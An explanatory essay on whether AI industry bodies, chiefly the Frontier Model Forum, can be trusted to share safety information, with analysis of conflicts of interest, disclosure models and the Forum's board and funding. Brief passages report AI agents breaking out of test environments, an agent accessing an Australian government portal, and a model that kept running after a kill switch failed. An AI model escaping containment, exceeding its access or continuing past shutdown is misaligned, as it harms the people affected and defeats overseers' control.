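# Can AI industry bodies be trusted to share safety information with governments and civil society?

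## Which industry bodies handle AI safety information, and who needs it

An AI industry body is an organisation that competing AI companies fund and govern together. Several work on safety. The most prominent is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. One of its stated aims is to help safety information pass between companies, governments and civil society (researchers, campaign groups, journalists and others outside both government and the companies). Safety information here means knowledge of a model's dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, how people misuse it, incidents, and how well its safeguards work. The companies that supply this information also gain or lose by what regulators do with it, which raises the question of how far outsiders can rely on what such a body passes on. Much of the answer depends on who learns what, from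 whom, and when.

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can discover and exploit security holes in widely used software. Some developers were in roughly this position in 2026. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that some companies had held back the wide release of their most advanced models so that key partners had time to patch their systems. The developer's own testers know first, and the company then tells the partners it chooses. The US government may find out before those partners do. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for a system through which companies submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The deadline for that system was early August, and in mid-July the administration had not yet published it. Rival developers,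 whose models may well have the same ability, hear of it if the company tells them. Outside researchers and the public usually find out last, from whatever the company decides to publish. Until someone else can test the model, all of these groups depend on the developer for the information.

Firms can be slow to disclose safety incidents. OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of break-outs by AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The Australian prime minister made this public on 23 September, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026).

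### The kinds of information and the people who need them

In a brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum sorts what its members share under three headings:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
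- Threats concern unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, and the information can be as specific as a suspected attacker or the technical traces of an intrusion.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, for instance helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The hacking ability in the example above is a capability of concern. There is no separate category for reports of incidents, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, though the weakness or capability behind an incident might fit an existing category.

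Companies hold most of this information because they have the model before anyone else does, and after release they run the service and can see how people use it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points to an attack carried out largely by AI that Anthropic caught through internal monitoring; no outsider had a comparable view. However, independent researchers did find some of the 2026 break-outs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, also tests frontier models, but only by agreement with the companies.

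Different recipients need different information. A rival developer needs the technical details quickly, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on another, and engineers can't fix a vulnerability from a general description. Banks, hospitals and utilities need to know which of their systems to patch and how soon. A government has to decide whether to act, so it needs to know how severe the danger is, who is exposed, and how much time is left. Government action can be drastic. Gold reported that by July 2026 the White House had limited releases through an export-control ban on Anthropic, which later ended, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model.

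An outside researcher needs the test conditions and, ideally, enough access to rerun the test. A company's statement that it looked for a dangerous ability and found little of it gives the researcher almost nothing to check. Journalists, campaign groups and the general public need an account of what happened and how the company responded, clear enough for them to judge the company's conduct. They don't need instructions for carrying out the attack, and there is a good case for withholding those from them.

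The phrase "sharing safety information" is therefore ambiguous. The exact text of a working jailbreak is useful to a rival company but dangerous to publish. An industry body could serve its members' engineers well, tell governments little and the public nothing, and still truthfully claim to share safety information. The Forum itself argues in its brief that a sharing scheme has to decide at the outset which recipients need which kinds of information. Otherwise some receive too much irrelevant information, and others receive none because nobody was assigned to tell them.

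### The Frontier Model Forum

In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement of July 2023, the four founders gave the new body four objectives. It was to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies, and support applications of AI to problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. The climate and cancer work has since dropped out. On its website the Frontier Model Forum now lists three mandates:

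1. to identify best practices and support the development of standards;
2. to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security;
3. to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry.

It focuses mainly on large risks to public safety, especially from weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. It is a non-profit whose members fund it and sit on its board, and it says it does not lobby.

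Information sharing has been part of the Forum's mandate since its founding in 2023, when the companies promised "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies, governments and "relevant stakeholders". The current wording is more specific about who those stakeholders are and names civil society among them. So far, the Forum has built only a voluntary agreement, dated March 2025, which it has piloted among its own members. It is still exploring sharing with governments.

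Membership is open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work. In 2023, the Forum defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, excludes every existing model. The Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms, on common benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. It chose this looser definition to let more developers in.

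The Forum's brief of May 2026 lists six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta (with Google DeepMind listed for Google). Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere are not members. The Forum says it wants to extend its sharing to other frontier companies, but for now a warning shared only through the Forum doesn't reach companies outside it.

### Other bodies, and the government's own channels

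In 2023, the Forum's founders said it would explore ways to support two existing organisations, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities, charities and media organisations to write guidance on the responsible use of AI. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, builds shared benchmarks, originally for the speed of AI hardware and software and more recently for the safety of what models produce. A newer group, the Coalition for Secure AI, publishes open guidance and tools for protecting AI systems against attack. All three produce material that anyone can use, and none of them works mainly on passing companies' confidential findings to governments.

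OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may soon form another industry body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards organisation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and says its standards would cover pre-release testing, incident reporting and the certification of external auditors. Nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers it would have. These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and the plan may well change.

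By late 2026 there was no public sign of a US information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. ISACs are hubs through which the owners of essential infrastructure in one sector, such as water, finance or healthcare, exchange warnings about threats. The White House called for an AI version in its 2025 AI Action Plan. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would probably let AI companies share information about threats with each other and brief the government on what they find, so that federal agencies could alert businesses quickly. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the project as "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date.

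A private group has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025. Its launch press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), does not claim that the group is the AI-ISAC the White House ordered, and no one has announced the launch of that centre.

In July 2026 the US government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security holes in software, including those that AI models discover. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and companies take part voluntarily, as lawyers explain in Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It collects reports of flaws, verifies them, removes duplicates, and helps get validated reports and patches to software vendors and operators who depend on the software. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that it brings together leading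 AI developers and providers of essential services, though officials would not name the developers. Gold Eagle has already begun taking in reports, the administration announced in The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

If the developer in the opening example took part in Gold Eagle, it could report each hole its model had found. But the public descriptions include no way for it to report the larger fact that a model with this ability exists, or what else the model might do.

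Companies have also made promises outside any standing body. In November 2026, ten of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to give early warnings and disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Google and Meta had not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, as BetaKit notes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

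### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", which people often use interchangeably. The differences greatly affect what an outsider can expect to hear.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, ahead of any particular event | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
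| Direction | Between all parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Obligation | Typically voluntary | Usually a legal duty, sometimes voluntary | Falls mainly to the affected developer, with outside help where needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |

The Forum's example of sharing is a developer briefing an agency on a new capability or on early results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). CISA runs a partnership for this kind of sharing, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. In its *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), CISA asks partners to routinely share trends, assessments and signs of malicious activity. It also offers a web form for notifying it of a particular incident, which fits the Forum's definition of a report except that the law doesn't require it.

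On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to notify it rapidly of incidents, with significant penalties for companies that break the rules. The law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that there is no draft legislation yet, and no definition of which companies or models it would cover.

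Incident response means stopping the damage. Fladgate reports that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers shut it down by hand. Those engineers were responding to an incident, whether or not they or their employer then told anybody about it.

The text of the Frontier Model Forum's brief defines information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, but the table summarising the definitions leaves out civil society and lists only industry, researchers and government. The same omission appears in slides of the same title that the Forum prepared for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop two days later. This may have been done only to save space, so we shouldn't read much into it. Still, civil society is the recipient with the least power to demand information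 if a company leaves it out.

Under these definitions, the developer in the opening example, which finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, has not had an incident. Nothing has happened yet, so the Forum's scheme requires no report, and any sharing of the finding is voluntary. The Forum would generally leave near misses and other early signals to voluntary channels too. It argues that broad reporting duties would obscure serious cases among trivial ones, and that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties. Both worries are reasonable, but they also suit companies that would rather not have a duty to report. According to its slides, the Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, so it handles information that companies are generally free to keep to themselves.

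## What a conflict of interest is and how it changes a report

A company that is allowed to withhold a finding often has a financial stake in whether it does. It might still report the finding promptly, but anyone who relies on its reports has to allow for the chance that it will keep quiet or send a milder version. The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, which has had a similar problem for decades with doctors and researchers who take money from drug companies.

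The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes Thompson's examples, in which the primary interest might be a patient's welfare or the validity of research and the secondary interest financial gain. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adjusted the definition to a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*).

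The secondary interest is usually legitimate. Companies are supposed to make money, and researchers may want promotion or their colleagues' respect. A secondary interest has undue influence when it gets more weight in a decision than it should and distorts the pursuit of the primary interest. The committee set no numerical threshold for undue influence and treated it as a judgement that depends on the setting.

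A conflict of interest therefore exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* says that the conflict lies in the situation, not in anyone's behaviour, and that it is "not intrinsically a bad thing". A researcher who distorts a result for money commits misconduct, which is a different and more serious charge. Some guidance, such as the international standard *Conflict of interest in organizations*, blurs this distinction by separating actual conflicts from apparent and potential ones. The Institute of Medicine committee had warned against that contrast because it suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody has done wrong.

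People who are told they have a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge their work, not their finances. The committee answered that most people affected by a professional's decision can't judge it, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Both points apply to AI, since outside researchers often can't rerun a company's tests.

### An engineer, an industry body and a government office

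The National Academies judge the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone holds the decision-maker to account.

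For an engineer who tests a company's models for dangerous abilities, the primary interest is an accurate result. But she also draws a salary, may own shares, and works alongside people who have spent a year building the model. She has considerable discretion, since she may decide how long to keep trying to draw out a dangerous ability, what counts as a success, and whether to look again at an odd result. The committee made the same point about the lead researcher in a clinical trial, who makes many small and often hidden decisions, such as whether the treatment caused a patient's bad reaction. Standard methods and an independent monitoring board leave less room for bias.

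An industry body is a harder case, because it may have no primary interest beyond serving its members. A trade association that openly argues for its members is doing its job. But the Frontier Model Forum has a conflict, because it has also taken on the public task of passing on safety information about the companies that fund and govern it.

The definition also covers organisations. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), an institution has a conflict when its own financial interests, or those of its senior officials, pose a risk of undue influence on decisions about its primary interests. The closest medical parallel to an AI industry body is a doctors' society that takes money from drug companies. The American Psychiatric Association reported that medical companies supplied about 28% of its income. The American Academy of Family Physicians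 expected about 42% of its 2006–07 budget to come from the pharmaceutical industry, and calculated that giving up all industry money would raise each member's annual dues by about $600, to about $1,000. A society for general internists capped funding from health-care companies at 10% of its operating budget, and at 5% from any single company.

A cap like that can work for a society of doctors because it can raise money from its own members instead. An AI industry body doesn't have that option, because its members are the companies whose models it would report on. Its conflict is also harder to review. A university can ask an official with nothing to gain to look into one professor's consulting work. But the Institute of Medicine warned that when the institution itself has the conflict, the officers who would review it may benefit from leaving things as they are.

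Finally, suppose a government office has a legal duty to promote the country's AI industry and another to test that industry's models. The committee called this a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest, because both duties have a claim to be primary. A doctor faces the same kind of conflict when she must keep a patient's infection confidential but also protect the people the patient might infect. The office may also have secondary interests. If it needs the companies' agreement to test their models, as CAISI does, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its reports could then lean the same way as the companies' own, for partly different reasons. But unlike an industry body, which answers mainly to its members, a government office usually answers to a legislature.

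Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said in The Carlat Report's *Jerome P. Kassirer, M.D. on Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that even a reader who knows about a person's financial tie doesn't know how to interpret what that person says. His journal had run an editorial which concluded that taking diet pills was less risky than staying obese, and one of its authors turned out to be a consultant to the maker of such a pill.

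Economists have studied how to interpret a report from a sender with a conflict of interest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of their models into two groups. In one, nobody can verify what the sender says. In the other, the sender can prove what it says and can't lie, but can stay silent. Some statements about AI safety can't be verified, and others can be proved.

### Statements that nobody can check

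*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a less informed receiver, whose action then affects them both. Game theorists call such advice "cheap talk" when the sender faces no direct penalty or reward for any message.

Suppose a company has found a danger in its model and knows how severe it is. The severity, *s*, ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). The regulator knows only that every value of *s* is equally likely. The regulator will choose how strict to be, *y*, also from 0 to 1, and would like *y* to equal *s*. The company would like *y* to equal *s* − *b*, where *b* is how much less strict it wants the regulator to be. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness it wanted. Both sides know *b*.

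An exact report can't work here. Let *b* be 0.05 and the severity 0.70. If the regulator took the company at its word, the company would report 0.65 and get exactly the strictness it wanted. A regulator who expected this would add the 0.05 back on, so the company would subtract more, and so on. However, a vague report can work. Suppose the company says only which of several ranges the severity falls in. The regulator then does best to choose the middle of that range, and understating the danger now means dropping a whole range, which may bring the strictness down further than the company wants. (In this model the company does want some regulation of a serious danger, only less than the regulator does.)

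For honest reporting to be stable, a company right on the border between two ranges must not care which one it names. Its preferred strictness must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two responses. Write *t*ᵢ for a border and *t*ᵢ₋₁ and *t*ᵢ₊₁ for the borders on either side of it. Then:

*t*ᵢ − *b* = ½ [ (*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

which rearranges to

*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) − 4*b*

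So each range is narrower than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* ranges and together they fill the scale, the top one has a width of 1/*N* − 2(*N* − 1)*b*. That width has to be more than zero, which gives the limit on the number of credible messages:

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

Dean (2017) derives the same result from an equivalent set-up in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. With *b* at 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages, which is allowed, and 1.2 for four, which isn't. The three messages cover severities from 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, and 0.87 to 1, and the regulator responds with a strictness of about 0.27, 0.70 and 0.93 respectively.

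Suppose the severity is 0.60 and the company would like a strictness of 0.55. If it truthfully names the middle range, the strictness will be 0.70, which is 0.15 higher than it wants. If it names the lowest range instead, the strictness will be 0.27, which is 0.28 lower than it wants. The truthful report gets the company closer to the strictness it wants, so it is better off telling the truth.

| Gap between company and regulator (*b*) | Most messages that can be credible | Severities behind the most reassuring message | Severities behind the most alarming message |
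|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.98 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.87 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

When several messages are possible, the reassuring ones cover the widest ranges of severity. At a gap of 0.05, "this is a minor problem" leaves more than half the scale open, whereas "this is severe" narrows it to the top 13%. A regulator should therefore learn more from a company's alarm than from its reassurance. It is already sensible to give extra weight to people who speak against their own interest, but here there is the further problem that even honest reassurance from a company with a conflict of interest has to be vague.

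That only holds if the company wants less regulation than the regulator does. A company has the opposite bias if it expects strict rules to hurt its rivals more than itself, or if it thinks a frightening model will impress investors. Its alarming messages are then the vague ones. A reader who doesn't know which way a company is biased can't apply the lesson.

At a gap of 0.25 or more, only one message is left, and it carries no information. This also hurts the company, which can't convince the regulator when it has a real emergency and so has its own reasons to want outside checks. The figures in the table are upper limits because, as Dean points out, a game like this always has a stable outcome in which the sender says anything at all and the receiver ignores it. Distrust can therefore sustain itself even where the two sides' interests are fairly close.

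The gap depends on who is listening. An engineer at a rival company who needs to block the same jailbreak wants much the same thing as the company that found it, so *b* is small. For a regulator who might ban the model, *b* is much larger. A company could therefore be precise with other companies' engineers and vague with the government without lying to either. The Forum built channels among its own members first, which would fit this pattern, although starting there may simply have been easier.

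### Results that a company can prove or keep back

If an outside tester certifies a company's results, or the law punishes false statements severely enough, readers can take the results the company publishes as true, but it can still choose not to publish some of them.

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) first analysed this situation and reached a surprisingly optimistic conclusion, that almost everyone discloses. Smith explains it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 would rather reveal their grade than have people assume it is 2.9. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and everyone above that reveals their grade too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues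 until only the worst student has nothing to gain from disclosing. If it worked for AI companies, they would publish their bad test results to avoid looking even worse.

Unravelling requires everyone to know that the sender has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information, and Smith explains the mechanism: a manager may have no information and no way to prove that. Someone with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for someone with no news.

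Suppose a model's safety, *x*, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. With probability *q*, the company has a test result that shows *x*, and otherwise it has no result. It wants the regulator to think the model is as safe as possible. The regulator believes any result the company publishes. If the company publishes nothing, the regulator assumes the model has the average safety of all models whose makers would publish nothing. The company therefore publishes any result better than that average, which makes the average the threshold, *T*, below which it withholds results.

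There are two ways for silence to come about. With probability 1 − *q* the company has no result, and the model's average safety is ½. With probability *qT* it has a result below the threshold, and the average is *T*/2. Weighting the two gives:

*T* = [ (1 − *q*) × ½ + *qT* × *T*/2 ] / [ (1 − *q*) + *qT* ]

Multiplying out leaves *qT*² + 2(1 − *q*)*T* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is

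*T* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

When *q* is 0.5, *T* is 0.41, so a company withholds the worst 41% of its results. When *q* is 0.9, it withholds the worst 24%, and when *q* is 0.99, the worst 9%. The regulator should also treat silence as stronger evidence of a bad result when *q* is higher. A silent company is hiding one about 29% of the time when *q* is 0.5, and about 68% of the time when *q* is 0.9.

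Outsiders can therefore reduce concealment without seeing any results, as long as they know that the company ran the test. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye showed that the threshold for withholding falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. In AI, a public register of planned tests could have the same effect. So could an option discussed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), in which outside evaluators who work inside a company publish its name and the purpose and dates of their review, but none of the findings. The notice itself would tell readers nothing about the findings, as the paper objects, but if the company is free to publish them and doesn't, readers can suspect that they were unfavorable.

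For the same reason, a company can most easily hide results that outsiders don't know to ask about. Outsiders expect a frontier developer to have tested its model's hacking ability, so saying nothing about it would look bad. Few would notice a missing result from an unusual test devised by an engineer at the company. A company can also avoid a bad result by never running the test.

Even when everyone knows that a result exists, a company may also withhold it because publishing could harm the company. Let *c* be the size of that harm, measured on the same scale as safety. A company at the threshold gets *T* − *c* if it publishes and *T*/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when *T* is 2*c*, so a harm of 0.1 is enough to keep the worst fifth of results unpublished. Smith thinks this kind of harm is the more likely explanation when a firm obviously has the information, for example when it blacks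 out parts of contracts it must file with the US securities regulator.

AI companies can point to real risks in publishing details, which may help attackers or competitors. But outsiders usually can't see how large those risks are, and a company can exaggerate them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which is about systems that make decisions about people, argues that claims about trade secrets and the risk of people gaming a system can shield conduct that is against the public interest. One way to test such a claim is to offer the company a confidential channel to a government tester. If the company was mainly worried about attackers, it should then drop most of its objection.

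### Asking several companies at once

An industry body can draw on several companies' knowledge, but this may not make it more reliable than any one of its members. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the true state of affairs and speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker gains nothing by consulting both and should hear only the less biased one.

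Krishna and Morgan's worked example suggests that adding a second expert could even do harm. One expert has a bias of 1/40 and the other a bias of 1/9. By the formula above, the less biased expert alone can send four credible messages, the vaguest covering 40% of the scale. With both experts speaking, Krishna and Morgan describe a stable outcome that also has four ranges, but the widest covers about 66% of the scale, so the decision-maker learns less.

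Experts who lean in opposite directions are more useful than experts who lean the same way. The decision-maker always gains from consulting both, unless both are extreme. This supports hearing from campaign groups as well as companies, but not conclusively. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* models experts who must first gather their information, and each may gather less because the others are there. The decision-maker can then be better off with a single biased expert, even if another with the opposite bias is available.

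The result for experts who lean the same way applies only partly to AI developers, who all have some interest in lighter regulation of their own models. Krishna and Morgan's experts know exactly the same thing, whereas each AI company knows its own models best and may have run tests that nobody else has, so pooling can add real information. If five companies test for the same weakness and each makes its own random errors, the combined result will be more accurate than any one of them, but if they all skew their results in the same direction, the combined result will be skewed too, and their agreement may make it more convincing.

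A regulator learns less from a joint statement that "members" found no serious problem than from a table showing which member ran which test. Readers of the joint statement are less likely to notice that one company's result is missing, which makes withholding safer. Krishna and Morgan also remark that a decision-maker would clearly gain if neither expert knew that the other was giving advice. A regulator can get closer to that by questioning companies separately than by waiting for their industry body to agree on a text.

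### Why companies sometimes report bad news anyway

In practice, firms disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith reports that Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) fitted voluntary-disclosure models to managers' earnings forecasts and found that managers forecast bad news more often than the models could explain. One likely reason is that, in the models, managers care only about what people think of the company today. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years may accept some embarrassment now to build a reputation for openness. This works best when the regulator eventually finds out the truth, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a company that reports no bad news is hiding some or has none to report.

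Liability also encourages disclosure, because managers may worry about lawsuits if they withhold bad news for too long. But it can also make them more guarded about what they put in writing, which is the Forum's worry about penalties. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger presumably depends on whether the law punishes the incident or its concealment. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds a more technical reason for candour, which is that firms can systematically disclose unfavourable news when outsiders know that disclosure costs a firm something but are unsure how much.

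A model with one sender also ignores the individual people in a company. An engineer may refuse to sign a misleading summary, or may give the full version to a journalist. Even if a leak reveals only that a worrying test took place, and not its results, *q* goes up and the company finds it harder to stay silent. Managers who expect leaks have less reason to conceal a result. How much these pressures restrain AI companies is an empirical question, and the late disclosures of 2026 suggest that they don't always work quickly.

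### What a reader needs in order to trust a report

The National Academies committee thought that trust in professionals was necessary but that people needed good reasons for it. Readers of a report about the safety of an AI model can look for competence, candour and a way to check its claims.

In both models, the company is competent enough to know exactly how severe the danger is or to have a correct result. A real company can run the wrong tests or stop too soon, then report in good faith that it found nothing. Removing every conflict of interest wouldn't prevent that. Industry bodies can help with this problem because they bring together people who know how to test these systems.

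Candour means reporting what the company knows, including bad results and abandoned tests. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can look at the company's incentives and at whether it has volunteered bad news before anyone else found it. A record of publishing only good news is weak evidence either way, because an honest company with safe models and a secretive one with dangerous models would both have such a record.

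When outsiders can check a company's claims, those claims become closer to verifiable results. The company doesn't have to publish everything to make this possible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which the company gets a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for sensitive details to be removed, while the evaluators keep control of the report. Outsiders also don't have to repeat all of the company's work. If a researcher can rerun one test in twenty, and chooses which one without telling the company in advance, the company has a reason to get all twenty right.

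## Whether the Frontier Model Forum is independent of its members

Outsiders can rarely rerun a company's tests, but they can often find out who controls the body that passes on the results. An industry body is independent if it can decide what to look into, what to conclude and what to publish without needing the consent of the companies it reports on. Outsiders don't see those decisions, so they have to go by simpler questions:

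- Who appoints the board, and who can remove its members?
- Who pays, and could the body survive if one payer left?
- Who hires the director?
- Can a member company block or change a publication?
- Do people from outside the companies sit on the board?
- Can staff report wrongdoing safely?

The Forum's first tax return, covering July 2023 to June 2024, has answers to several of these questions. It is a Form 990, the yearly return that US non-profits file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and it covers governance as well as money. Siviq, a website that republishes such data, has a copy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) covers the later period.

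### The board and the money

The Forum's members are companies, and according to the filing, each voting member appoints one director. The filing doesn't cover removing directors, but the seats appear to belong to the companies, not the directors. OpenAI's seat, for example, had passed from Anna Makanju to Sasha Baker by the time of the annual report.

Makanju was OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, a page about its executive director. The other company directors in the first year were Michael Sellitto, Natasha Crampton, Nicklas Lundblad (who by elimination held Google's seat) and, until October 2023, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The annual report lists six directors:

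| Company | Director | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
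| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the Forum's six board members have policy or global affairs in their titles, and none of the six titles mentions model testing or safety research. Companies commonly send policy staff to industry bodies, and doing so isn't improper. But people in these jobs usually represent their company to governments, and as board members they also oversee what the Forum tells governments. The head of a testing team might feel this conflict less, though the company would still pay her salary.

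The Forum took in $2,001,096 in its first year, all but $1,096 from membership dues. Those dues averaged $500,000 for each of the four founding members. The annual report gives revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, which is also $500,000 each across six members, so the Forum probably charges a flat fee.

These sums are small for the companies, but if one of the six left, the Forum would lose about a sixth of its income. The society of general internists described earlier wouldn't take more than 5% of its budget from any one company.

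The Forum has some financial protection. It spent only about $1.03 million in its first year and ended it with net assets of about $975,000, nearly enough for another year at that rate. Its costs have presumably risen since, because the executive director had no staff until March 2024. In 2024, new members had to promise at least three years of financial support, according to the Forum's *Membership*. This commitment makes it harder for a company to leave over one awkward report, but the company can still tell the Forum that it may not renew.

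Members have equal seats on the board and apparently pay equal fees, which makes the Forum fairly independent of any single member. If one company wanted to suppress a finding about its own model, the other five could in principle overrule it, and they might want to because they compete with it. But they could do this only if the board decides by majority rather than unanimously, and the filing doesn't give the voting rule.

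The Forum is much less independent of its members as a group. If it learned of a weakness in every member's models that might lead a government to delay their release, every company on the board would have a reason to prefer a milder report. The Forum's annual report lists no director from outside the companies who could object.

### What "independent" means on the tax form

Outsiders did not have a majority on the Forum's board. Its tax filing lists four of the five voting directors as independent, but the word has an unusual meaning on that form.

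Under the IRS instructions, a director is independent if all of the following were true throughout the year (simplifying slightly):

1. The organisation didn't pay the director as an officer or employee, and nobody else paid the director for work done for the organisation.
2. The director didn't earn more than $10,000 from the organisation as a contractor, leaving aside reasonable pay for sitting on the board.
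3. Neither the director nor a family member had a transaction with the organisation of a kind that it must report to the IRS.
4. The director and their family had no such dealings with any related organisation either.

The IRS test of a director's independence depends mostly on whether the director takes money out of the organisation. The Forum's directors from member companies took none. They each spent about an hour a week on the Forum, which reported that nobody else paid them for that work. A director can also pass the test while representing a company that pays dues to the Forum. The IRS says that directors can count as independent however much they donate, and that they can also do so if they receive only the normal financial benefits of belonging to a business league, the Forum's tax category.

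The fifth director was almost certainly Chris Meserole, the executive director, whom the filing lists as both a director and a paid officer. He was the only director who didn't represent an AI company, but he would fail the test for independence because the Forum paid him. The other four directors counted as independent even though they represented AI companies.

The agency's definition of independence is far from the ordinary one. In one of its own examples, a director who owns more than 35% of a law firm is not independent because the firm charged the organisation $120,000 for legal work. She would fail the test even if she had never dealt with an AI company, while an executive whose employer pays the Forum $500,000 a year passes.

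The Forum didn't choose this definition of "independent". The IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* requires organisations to use its test and notes that the word may have other meanings elsewhere. The test is a reasonable way to spot insiders who might profit from a non-profit's funds, but it doesn't show whether the Forum is free to publish something its members dislike.

### The conflict-of-interest policy and protection for staff

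The Forum reported that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy. Each director signs a statement every year confirming that they have read it and will comply, and "certain individuals" must also disclose financial interests and family ties that could cause a conflict.

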